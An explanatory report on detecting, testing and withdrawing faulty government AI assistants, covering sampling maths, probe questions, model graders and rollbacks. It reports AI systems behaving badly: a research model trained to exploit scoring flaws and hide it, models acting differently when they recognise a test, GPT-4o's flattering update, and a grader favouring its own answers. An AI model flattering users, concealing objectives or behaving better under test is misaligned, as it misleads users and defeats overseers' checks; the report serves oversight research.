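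The largest experiments measure open persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. With every method of persuasion combined, the models moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

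Hackenburg and colleagues also found that additional training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made less difference. So a supplier can do more to make a model persuasive, but an operator that controls only the prompt can still make a substantial difference. The methods worked mainly by getting the model to offer more facts and figures, and they also made its claims less accurate.

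Views about candidates are harder to shift. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, ran an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The scale measures how strongly people preferred a candidate, not how many changed their vote.

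An official assistant would probably have a smaller effect per conversation. Most people will ask it about a passport or a payment and read a few sentences, whereas these participants had agreed to discuss politics at some length. But the participants often knew the chatbot was arguing a case, and people who think they are getting neutral information from their government have less reason to be on guard.

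The bigger difference is that an official assistant has no opponent. If two opposing campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect cancels out, but a default adviser that leans one way moves everyone who relies on it in that direction. Even a one-point shift could matter in a close referendum, although no experiment has measured the effect of a slanted official assistant on a whole population.

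### Published prompts, change logs and outside tests

Publishing the system prompt is the most direct protection against hidden instructions from the operator. It is feasible, since Anthropic publishes the prompts of its consumer chatbots and xAI began publishing Grok's after the incident in May 2025. If America.gov's prompt had been public, reporters could have checked it for a rule about political questions instead of guessing at one from a handful of refusals.

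Operators can fairly object that a published prompt helps people who want to get round its restrictions. They could meet most of this objection by keeping the security filters private and publishing the rules on which subjects the assistant avoids, which sources it prefers and what it must leave out. Asking the chatbot for its instructions is no substitute for publishing them, because it may decline, as America.gov's did, or make them up.

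A published prompt also covers only part of the system. It wouldn't reveal a separate guardrail that blocks a question before the model reads it, or a page removed from the source index. It can't reveal flattery, because no one wrote an instruction to flatter. And the public has to trust that the operator is using the published text.

A public change log would show when the assistant's prompt, guardrails, source index or model version changed, why, and which office approved the change. For America.gov, an entry for 29 September could have settled whether officials had introduced a rule on political questions or the models had been inconsistent. A log would also deter some changes, because officials would have to give their reasons in public.

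The operator could leave an entry out or rewrite it later. Publishing a hash of the prompt with each change would partly address this. A hash is a short code computed from the full text. It reveals nothing useful about the text, but changing a single letter produces a different code. An auditor could later ask for the prompt in use on a given day, compute its hash and check it against the published one. This would expose an operator that had altered an old prompt, but not one that had secretly run a second prompt alongside it.

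An operator also can't log what its supplier doesn't disclose. The operator's contract could require the supplier to keep each version of the model fixed and give notice before replacing it. The operator would then know when the model changed, but it still wouldn't know what the supplier had trained into it.

Outside tests don't depend on anyone's honesty about the settings. Journalists found America.gov's refusals within hours, without any special access. But they were looking for an obvious change on a famous subject, and a grant that disappears from the answers to carers would attract far less attention. Outsiders also can't see the passages the model received, so it's hard for them to tell whether a bad answer came from a bad page or a bad instruction.

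Investigators' level of access matters greatly when the aim is hidden in the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them this. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed to find it.

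A government that buys a finished model is usually in the same position as the fourth team, as are journalists and academics. If they ask enough questions in enough wordings, they can show that an assistant flatters its users or leaves things out. Finding no such problem is weaker evidence, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The operator of a model that will advise a whole population could make access for independent auditors a condition of the contract, including access to training records that the operator itself may never see.

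## How errors can be found when everyone uses the same system

Outside testers see only the answers to their own questions. The operator may have a record of every conversation, but its staff can't read them all.

### How long random checks take

Suppose a national assistant gives ten million answers a day, and a fault makes one answer in 100,000 wrong. If staff review 1,000 randomly chosen answers a day, they will find the first faulty one after 100 days on average. By then the fault will have misled about 10,000 people.

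They could easily be less lucky than that. If a fault affects a share q of all answers, the chance that n random reviews include at least one faulty answer is

1 − (1 − q)^n

For a 95 per cent chance, n has to be about 3 divided by q, which comes to 300,000 reviews in this example.

| Answers reviewed per day | Average wait for the first case | Wait for a 95% chance of finding one | People misled by then |
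|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 days | 300 days | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 30 days | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 3 days | 300 |

At two minutes an answer, about four people could review 1,000 answers a day, but 100,000 would take more than 400 people. The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every faulty answer they read. If they recognise only one in four, each wait is four times as long.

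Random checks work much better for common faults than for rare ones. The Journal of Accountancy describes a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the American tax authority (IRS). Its auditors listened to 200 recorded calls from early 2025 and judged that 52 of the callers, or 26 per cent, had received poor service. A sample of that size puts the true rate between about 20 and 32 per cent, which was precise enough for TIGTA to estimate that about a million of the 3.8 million callers had been poorly served. But if a fault had affected only one call in 100,000, the chance of finding it in 200 recordings would have been 0.2 per cent.

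### Sampling by language, region and topic

Operators can find rare faults sooner if they know where they are likely to occur. Suppose all 100 of the daily errors occur in one language, which accounts for 1 per cent of answers. A random sample of 1,000 contains about ten answers in that language, so the average wait to find an error is still 100 days. If reviewers instead take 50 answers from each of 20 languages, a method called stratified sampling, the wait falls to 20 days. The main language then gets fewer reviews, and the operator has to weight the results by each language's share of use to estimate the overall error rate.

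Reviewers have good reason to check each language separately. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers about the American midterm elections from seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which found significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions. Sometimes the fault is in the software that delivers the answers. TIGTA (2026) recommended that the IRS let people type questions into the Spanish version of its debt collection chatbot, as they already could in English. Reviewers who read only English conversations would not have noticed that the Spanish version lacked this feature.

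Rules also vary by region. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, reports that the model Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. A reviewer in London might have approved that answer.

Users of one model share its errors, so reviewers can find them by sampling answers by topic. If 100 people a day ask about the same obscure grant and all get the same wrong answer, a reviewer needs to read only one of those answers to find the error. If software sorts questions into 50,000 topics, and staff check one answer from each of 1,000 new topics a day, they will cover every topic in 50 days and reach the one with the error after about 25 on average. They can find serious errors sooner by starting with the topics where a mistake does the most harm.

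### Asking the same questions every day

A probe set is a fixed list of questions with known answers, which the operator repeatedly puts to the live system. The operator will find the fault on the first day if the list includes the obscure grant, but will never find it this way otherwise. If 100 people ask each question every day and the assistant gives ten million answers a day, there are 100,000 different questions, so a list of 5,000 covers one in twenty.

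Auditors have long tested human staff in this way. For TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026), auditors visited the IRS's walk-in offices during the 2025 tax season. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that they asked one of three general tax questions at each office they got into. On 20 visits, staff incorrectly answered the question about whether someone could recover their share of a joint refund that the IRS had used to pay a spouse's old tax debt. Security guards turned the auditors away nine times, and two offices had unexpectedly closed.

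The auditors had to visit many offices because each member of staff might answer differently. With a single assistant, the operator can test the system everybody uses from a desk, with one set of questions, as often as it likes. Each question still needs several wordings, because a model can answer one wording correctly and another incorrectly.

When a department changes a threshold, somebody has to update the expected answer in the probe set, or the test will mark correct answers as wrong. That is also a good time to add questions, since the assistant may still be using the old figure.

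### How Britain tested GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is the best-documented official assistant. Its developers at the Government Digital Service (GDS) judge it on six criteria, which they set out in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The last column shows how an answer about child benefit might fail each one.

| Criterion | What GDS looks for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content | It adds a rule that is in none of the passages |
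| Relevance and answer rate | It addresses the question, and handles questions outside its scope correctly | It explains a different benefit |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact matches GOV.UK | It gives last year's threshold |
| Factual completeness | It includes all the necessary details | It leaves out the tax charge on high incomes |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It says yes in the morning and no in the afternoon |
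| Reputational safety | It avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | It mocks the person asking |

Before changing the assistant, GDS runs automated tests on questions with known answers and uses a language model to grade some of the results. Experts read conversations and score the answers, and security teams try to make the system misbehave. Once the assistant is live, software monitors it continuously and flags possible problems for a person to review. Each new version has to improve on at least one of the six criteria without getting worse on the others.

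*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that GDS invited 1,000 users to try an early version of its AI system, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK, and some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Experts from the tax authority helped score the next version's answers (Government Digital Service, 2024).

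The Government Digital Service (GDS) describes the two public pilots that followed in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76 per cent in GDS's earliest benchmark to 90 per cent in its latest. Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed were correct but covered only part of the question.

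This definition is strict, so the remaining 10 per cent of answers are not all false. Some could still mislead people, and a single figure for all topics doesn't show whether the failures are mostly about passport photos or tax. GOV.UK Chat also answered only 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If GDS measured accuracy only on answered questions, about 79 per cent of the questions within its scope got a fully accurate answer.

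Assessors reviewed answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot. A random sample of that size can measure 90 per cent accuracy to within about two percentage points, which is enough to compare versions. But such a sample would have a 1.3 per cent chance of including a fault that affects one answer in 100,000. Even if experts had read all 26,500 answers from both pilots, the chance would have been 23 per cent.

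The security results have a similar limit. GDS counted 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving harmful or inappropriate replies, and its guardrails stopped all of them. By the same arithmetic, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. After the launch in the app, GDS reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot (Government Digital Service (2026)). At 90 per cent accuracy, about 1,500 of the first 15,000 answers would have fallen short of GDS's standard.

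GDS still measured far more than the IRS did. The IRS introduced automated chatbots in 2021, but TIGTA's auditors found that it had no reliable figures on how people used its chat services, according to FedScoop. One IRS report showed a single employee handling 603 live chats at once, when the system allowed three. TIGTA published the audit as *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). In June 2026, after the audit, TIGTA was still urging the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its debt collection chat services, Glover reports in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (2026).

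### Why omissions are harder to catch than inventions

The day after GDS announced GOV.UK Chat, The Times reported on an answer about tax-free childcare, a government scheme that helps working parents pay for care. According to Public Sector Network, a user with an income of £99,000 asked what would happen if it rose by £1,000. The assistant reportedly said they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit that affected them at that level.

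In fact, parents lose the support when their expected "adjusted net income" exceeds £100,000. A rise to exactly £100,000 doesn't exceed that limit, so the conclusion could have been correct. But adjusted net income includes more than salary, so a parent with a £100,000 salary and £50 of bank interest could lose the support, and the answer gave that parent no reason to check.

The tax expert Dan Neidle told The Times that the assistant gave misleading answers about tax. The reported examples included capital gains tax (Think Digital Partners, 2026). Britain's technology department disputes his criticism and says the assistant responded appropriately to his questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*.

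*The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), describes similar problems in the assistant's answers to common tax questions that LITRG asked in May. The assistant wrongly said that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. It also said that a person with a £33,000 pension did not need to give back their winter fuel payment, although other income could have taken them over the £35,000 limit. The rest of that answer advised checking the limit, but a reader might have stopped at "No". The results suggested an accuracy below 90 per cent, but the sample was much smaller and covered only tax.

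When the consumer organisation Which? asked about tax on rent, the assistant left out new reporting rules for landlords who earn more than £50,000. It explained the rules in detail when Which? asked about them directly. A test containing only the direct question would have missed this omission, which affects landlords who don't know to ask about the rules.

A reviewer can find an invented rule by checking each sentence of the answer against the source. This check doesn't reveal omissions. To find those, the reviewer has to know the whole rule already and work out which parts matter to the user. A guardrail that compares the answer with the retrieved passages can also miss omissions, because every sentence in an incomplete answer may match. Users are the least likely to notice an omission, because they didn't know the rule when they asked.

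An operator could find some errors by asking the same question about a family with an income of £95,000 and then £105,000. If the assistant says yes both times, it has missed the threshold between those incomes, and a program can detect this without an expert reading either answer. This method works for limits that somebody has already listed, but it won't reveal an exception that nobody thought to test.

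### What outside tests found

Majithia and colleagues at the ODI built a much larger set of test questions, CitizenQuery-UK, from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. It has 22,066 questions on 16 subjects, and each question has an expected answer. A language model wrote the questions and answers, varying the age, education, income and region of the imaginary person asking. The researchers modelled the wording on real posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, because questions written by models tend to be stiffer than the ones people ask. They kept part of the set private, which makes it harder for a supplier to train a model on the answers.

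ODI tested most of the models on 7,355 questions and the ChatGPT models on 500. The models almost never declined to answer, even though some of their answers were badly wrong. ODI reports that an answer from Llama 3.1 8B described a court order as essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. A parent who believed this could pay for a court case they didn't need.

Even this test could miss an omission like the one in The Times. Like the test of Digital Green's farm advice, it splits each answer into claims and measures precision, the share of them that the reference answer supports. It calculates recall as the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

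2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference contains ten facts, including the £100,000 limit. An answer that gives only the other nine has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9, so it scores 0.95. The limit counts no more than any other fact, although it decides whether the parent gets any money. The answer could score 1 without mentioning the limit if it split the other nine facts into ten supported claims.

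CitizenQuery-UK is a broad test, but it covers only one moment. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, which would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot. People scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on democratic questions.

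Many of the answers were accurate, but some changed from one day to another, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also presented outdated information as current, and described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few to measure a chatbot's general accuracy, but repeating them daily is useful because it can catch errors that come and go. If an answer is wrong on one day in seven, a single test has an 86 per cent chance of missing the error, while ten daily tests have a 21 per cent chance of all missing it.

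A tester can distinguish random variation from a change in the system by asking the same question many times each day. If the answers vary from minute to minute, the variation is probably random. If they are all correct on Sunday and all wrong on Monday, somebody has probably changed the model or its sources.

Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. Full Fact (2026) reports that several models repeated misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after its fact-checkers wrote about them. An operator that corrects a page should therefore ask the model the question again to see whether the answer has changed.

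Both organisations tested general models and commercial chatbots, so their results don't measure the accuracy of any official assistant. But outsiders could use the same methods on GOV.UK Chat or America.gov if the operator allowed thousands of automated questions.

### Restoring a comparison group

Reviewers can identify a wrong answer but not what people did because of it. Suppose claims for a benefit fall by 8 per cent in the year after a government introduces its assistant. The assistant may have discouraged people from claiming, or wages may have risen so that fewer people qualified. When everybody uses the assistant, researchers have no comparison group to show which explanation is right.

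Partial use doesn't solve the problem if people choose for themselves whether to use the system. GOV.UK Chat is available only in an app. People who install government apps are probably better than average at filling in online forms, so they might claim more often than other people even if the assistant gave them poor advice.

A staggered rollout provides a comparison group until the last region joins. Suppose claims fall from 50 to 46 per 1,000 families in the regions that get the assistant first, and from 50 to 49 in those still waiting. Judging by the waiting regions, claims would probably have fallen by one anyway, so the assistant's estimated effect is a fall of three. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is more likely if the government chooses the first regions by lottery.

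The operator can continue to give some users the current version and others a new one, chosen at random, and compare what they do next. Suppose 60 per cent of eligible people normally claim a benefit after asking about it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 59 per cent, the operator would need about 38,000 eligible people in each group. That is far more than the 7,800 people who used GOV.UK Chat in its first seven weeks, but small for a service with millions of users.

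Even a national service has too few users to find very rare faults by comparing groups given different versions. If a new version stopped one person in 100,000 from claiming, the operator would need about 38 billion people in each group to detect it. It would have to compare only people who asked about the affected subject, which requires some idea of what the fault is. Farm advice is also harder to test because farmers who follow it can change prices for those who don't.

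GDS has made few comparisons of this kind. It did not compare the first version of its assistant with ordinary search because its existing measures were unsuitable. In the app pilot, it tested different response speeds with 144 people, which showed which speeds they preferred but not whether they then did the right thing. In March 2026, GDS said that later that year it would start testing ways to offer the assistant across the GOV.UK website. If it shows the assistant to a random share of visitors, it could compare their later claims and tax returns with those of the other visitors.

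### Linking advice to what happened next

Any such comparison needs data on outcomes. Researchers judged the NHS 111 helpline's advice by linking calls to hospital and death records. An operator could similarly link benefits advice to claims, and farm advice to insurance records or crop surveys.

Suppose tax records show that 10,000 parents who asked about a childcare scheme were eligible, and that 60 per cent of such parents usually apply. If the share drops to 45 per cent after a change to the system prompt, 1,500 fewer parents are applying. The operator should then read those conversations closely, even if every answer passed its earlier checks. Linking conversations to tax records in this way can uncover omissions that reviewers missed, including advice that wrongly discouraged parents who never complained.

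Collecting people's questions to find errors reduces their privacy. A question about benefits can reveal an illness, a debt, a violent partner or a doubtful immigration status. If the government can link questions to names, some people will stop asking. They may be those who most need confidential advice, and their absence would also make the data less reliable.

Which? reports that GDS keeps GOV.UK Chat's logs for 12 months and stores them separately from the identities people use to log in. This protects privacy by limiting what a leak could expose, but makes it hard to find out whether a parent who asked about childcare later applied.

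One compromise is for a separate body to match conversations to claims using coded identifiers and give the operator only totals. Another is for the operator to ask for volunteers, although people who agree may differ from those who refuse. A third is to compare the number of questions and claims in each district without linking individuals, but other differences between districts would hide a small effect.

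None of these would help with harm that appears after the logs are deleted, such as a smaller state pension. The operator could keep a record of only the topic, date and system version for longer. This would show which version was faulty, but not whom it had misled.

### When a model grades the answers

Since people can review only a tiny fraction of ten million answers a day, operators use language models to grade them. Suppose 100 of each day's answers are faulty, and a grading model reads every answer, flags 90 of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If staff review 1,000 of the roughly 100,000 flagged answers at random each day, they will find the first faulty one in about a day. It would take them about 100 days if they picked the 1,000 from all the answers.

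The grader helps only if it applies the rule more accurately than the assistant does. If it makes the same error, it may flag the faulty answers no more often than the good ones. It would then flag one of the 100, and the average wait would return to 100 days. If it flagged none of them, staff who read only flagged answers would never find the fault. A grader from another company only partly solves this, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

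In CitizenQuery-UK, Majithia and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to check the answers of all the models, including its own. It gave itself an average of 0.842, above the 0.815 it gave Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model from Google. The researchers warn that this score may reflect a model's tendency to favour its own answers. They also had people check 100 outputs from different stages of the process and found that the grading largely agreed with human judgement. That is reassuring about common errors, but a check of this size would probably miss a rare mistake that the grader and the assistant share.

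An operator can reduce this risk by giving the grader an answer written by an expert, so that it doesn't have to interpret the rule itself. The operator can also plant known errors, as the Dhaka researchers did with pesticide doses, and count how many the grader catches. These should include missing exceptions as well as wrong numbers. People should also review some of the answers the grader has approved, since a shared error would be among them.

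### When a model suspects a test

Recent models often treat a prompt as a possible test, and some then behave differently. This matters little for errors caused by missing knowledge, because a model that has only last year's threshold will give that figure whether or not it recognises the test. The danger is greater for faults such as flattery, because a model capable of an honest answer might give one only when the question looks like a test.

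Test questions can be easy for a model to recognise because they tend to be complete, correctly spelled and about exactly one rule. A worried parent may write three half-sentences and leave out their income. To keep staff from recognising them, TIGTA's auditors arrived unannounced and asked what an ordinary taxpayer might ask. An operator could base its test questions on real conversations, with personal details removed, and send them through the public app at ordinary times of day.

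The operator could then check whether its probes pass as real questions by comparing the model's answers to both on the same topics. Suppose experts find errors in 20 of 1,000 answers to probes and 50 of 1,000 answers to the public. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The model may be more accurate when it detects a test, or the public's questions may be harder. To find out which, the operator could resubmit the public's exact questions as probes. If the error rate stays at 5 per cent, the original probes were too easy. If it falls to 2 per cent, something about the test conditions is changing the answers, and the probe results make the model look safer than it is.

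## How a faulty assistant can be withdrawn and its harm repaired

Once an operator knows that its assistant is giving wrong answers, it has to stop them, keep some service running, and provide a remedy, which means finding the people already misled and putting things right. These tasks can conflict. Switching off the whole system stops the correct answers along with the wrong ones, and deleting the faulty version and its records may destroy the only evidence of who needs a remedy.

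### How delay adds up

The number of people misled before a fault is withdrawn is roughly

people misled = wrong answers per day × (days to detect + days to decide + days to withdraw)

Suppose a fault causes the assistant to give 500 wrong answers every day, each of which misleads one person. Staff take 30 days to detect the fault, managers take five days to decide what to do, and engineers take one day to withdraw the assistant.

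| Change to the process | Total delay | People misled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 days | 18,000 |
| Engineers withdraw the fault in an hour | 35 days | 17,500 |
| Managers decide in one day | 32 days | 16,000 |
| Staff detect the fault in 10 days | 16 days | 8,000 |

Detection matters most in this example, as it usually will for rare faults. Once a newspaper has published the wrong answers, the only delays left are in deciding to withdraw the assistant and in withdrawing it.

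An operator can decide on a withdrawal faster if it has already settled what will trigger one and who can order it. For example, a duty officer could replace all answers about childcare on a Saturday night with a link to the official page, and managers could decide on Monday whether to repair the system or take it offline.

### What a rollback has to restore

A rollback returns a live system to an earlier version. Rolling back an assistant means restoring several parts, and the operator can restore only those whose earlier versions it has kept.

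| Part | What the operator has to keep | Why restoring it alone may not bring back the old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Access to the exact dated version | Staff may have rewritten the prompt for a newer model |
| System prompt | The full text of every version | A newer model may follow the same words differently |
| Source index | A copy of the passages and the numbers that represent their meaning | The old copy lacks rules that have changed since |
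| Search model, which computes those numbers | The exact version | Numbers from different search models are not comparable |
| Guardrails | The rules, and any model that applies them | An old filter may miss a new model's mistakes |

DSIT's October 2025 record of GOV.UK Chat lists the exact versions of the language model and the search model. The version of the source index is harder to specify because the index changes every day. It took up 36.9 gigabytes, so keeping a full copy each day would take about 13.5 terabytes a year. A government could afford that, and storing only the changes would take much less space.

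Suppose that on 10 April GDS discovers that a system prompt introduced on 3 April makes the assistant leave out exceptions. If GDS restores the whole system to its 2 April state, the assistant may lose tax thresholds that departments published for the new tax year on 6 April. GDS would do better to combine the old prompt with the current index, but staff would need to test that combination first because it has never run before.

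Replacing the model can change several parts of an assistant at once. In GOV.UK Chat, one model sorted the questions, wrote the answers and helped check them, so replacing it would have changed all three steps. The new model may also not support the old one's settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company's newer models reject custom values for "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is. An operator that relied on a low temperature to keep answers consistent can't use that setting with these models.

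GOV.UK Chat uses earlier messages to interpret new questions, so a restored version might repeat a wrong answer that is still in somebody's chat. The operator may also need to close or correct any conversations that contain the error.

### When the old version no longer exists

A government can roll back to an older model only until the supplier retires it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after it is retired. Cloud companies that host the models can set their own retirement dates.

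The GOV.UK Chat record lists Claude Sonnet 4, hosted by Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*, the model reached end of life on 14 October 2026, less than 17 months after its launch. GDS can therefore no longer restore the system described in the record unless it has arranged private access to the model.

Sixty days may be too short to find a rare fault in the replacement, since random checks can take months. Even an operator that switched models on the day it received notice could easily lose access to the old one before it discovered the fault.

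Keeping an old model in reserve also takes some work. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives most models launched since September 2026 a six-month notice period, and some only 45 days. During that period, customers may lose access to a model if they don't use it for 15 days, so an operator that kept the old version only for emergencies might find it unavailable. Sending it a few test questions every week would prevent this and show whether its answers were still acceptable.

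A government could avoid a supplier's retirement dates by running the model on its own computers, if the supplier makes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) available. The government would then have to maintain and secure the system itself. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make old models available again one day. Preserved weights might help someone investigate an error that harmed people years earlier, but they don't help an operator that needs the old model immediately.

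Restoring an earlier version can also make the system less secure. Anthropic describes its newer models as safer, though it is judging its own products. A rollback may undo the operator's repairs too. If staff changed a guardrail in March to stop a trick that made the assistant give harmful advice, restoring February's version would make the trick work again, and by then more people may know it. It is usually safer to restore only the earlier version of the part that caused the fault, keep the latest security filters, and repeat the security tests before the public uses the combination.

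### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, far more than any government assistant has.

The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses on several measures and making high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

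Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests generally looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it gave more weight to the user trial than to the testers' impressions.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
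| Friday 25 April | Release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

OpenAI rolled back the update after widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) gives the order in which users got the old version back.

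The rollback ended about five days after the release began. OpenAI spent roughly three of those days finding the problem, less than one deciding what to do and one restoring the old version. This was fast, but OpenAI had two advantages that many governments would lack. The first was that it had trained the model, so it still had the previous version. A government that bought the model could have changed its own prompt on Sunday, but could have restored the old version only if the supplier still offered it. The second advantage was that OpenAI's users could see the fault themselves, because exaggerated praise is easier to notice than a missing exception to a benefit rule.

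OpenAI said afterwards that problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability could block a launch even when the user trial went well. It began adding tests for flattery, promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, and considered letting volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small changes in future, along with their known limitations.

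### Why MyCity stayed online

New York City's MyCity chatbot had a much longer delay, almost all of it after the fault was public. The city launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check local rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) describes tests that its reporters and those of THE CITY, another news organisation, ran in 2024. The chatbot wrongly told them that it was legal for businesses to take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and for landlords to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

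The chatbot was still online on 2 April 2024, when The Markup published a follow-up, *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active*. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to leave it online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, promised to fix the problems. The city improved some answers, appeared to limit which questions the chatbot would take, and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice.

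Limiting the questions could have reduced wrong answers. The disclaimer could help only if users acted on it, and a shop owner who had to check every answer with a lawyer would have little reason to use the chatbot.

In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said the city would close it to save about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after seeing the news reports. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and was sending visitors to its main website. The city government has since begun to use AI more, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

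The chatbot therefore stayed online for at least 22 months after the reporters exposed it. If it misled only ten business owners a day, it would have misled more than 6,700 in that time. Adams had defended the project as part of an ambitious plan for the city's digital services, whereas Mamdani could blame its failure on his predecessor. An operator could let someone outside the project order a withdrawal, so that it doesn't depend on a change of leadership.

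America.gov stopped answering some political questions on the day it opened (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). The contrast suggests that New York's delay was not mainly technical.

### What a staged release would have limited

A staged release gives a change to a small share of users first, and to more users only if nothing goes wrong. The security company CrowdStrike did not stage an update it sent to customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024.

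The update contained new rules for recognising attacks. One rule made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. In earlier tests the rule had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never needed to read it. A separate checking program also passed the update, because it was designed on the mistaken assumption that all 21 pieces would be there.

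CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Withdrawing the update did not fix the computers that had already crashed. It took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

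If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already released changes to its main program in stages, starting with its own staff. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company did not release these rules in stages because they had to keep up with new attacks. After the crash, it began to do so and gave customers more control over when they received the rules.

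Operators of assistants could make the same mistake by testing a new model for months but adding a new web page to the source index as soon as a department publishes it. Delaying every page would also delay corrections. One solution is to publish ordinary corrections at once, but run the relevant probe questions before the assistant uses a page that changes who qualifies for a benefit.

Staged release works best when a fault is obvious immediately, as a crashed computer is. Suppose a national assistant gives ten million answers a day, and a fault in a new version makes one answer in 100,000 wrong. Staff who review 1,000 of the new version's answers at random each day will need 100 days on average to find an error. In that time, the fault will mislead 10,000 people if everybody has the new version, or 100 if only 1 per cent do. But the operator would have to keep the release at 1 per cent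 for those 100 days, delaying any improvements for other users.

Staged release helps less if the operator relies on complaints to detect faults. Suppose one misled person in 100 complains, and staff investigate after five complaints. The fault will mislead about 500 people before anyone investigates, however small the first stage is. This takes five days at full release and 500 days at 1 per cent. Staging still reduces the harm after that point. If the decision and withdrawal take another three days, the fault misleads 300 more people at full release but only three at 1 per cent.

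OpenAI's trial of the flattering model also shows that a small first stage is not enough if the company mainly measures whether people like the answers.

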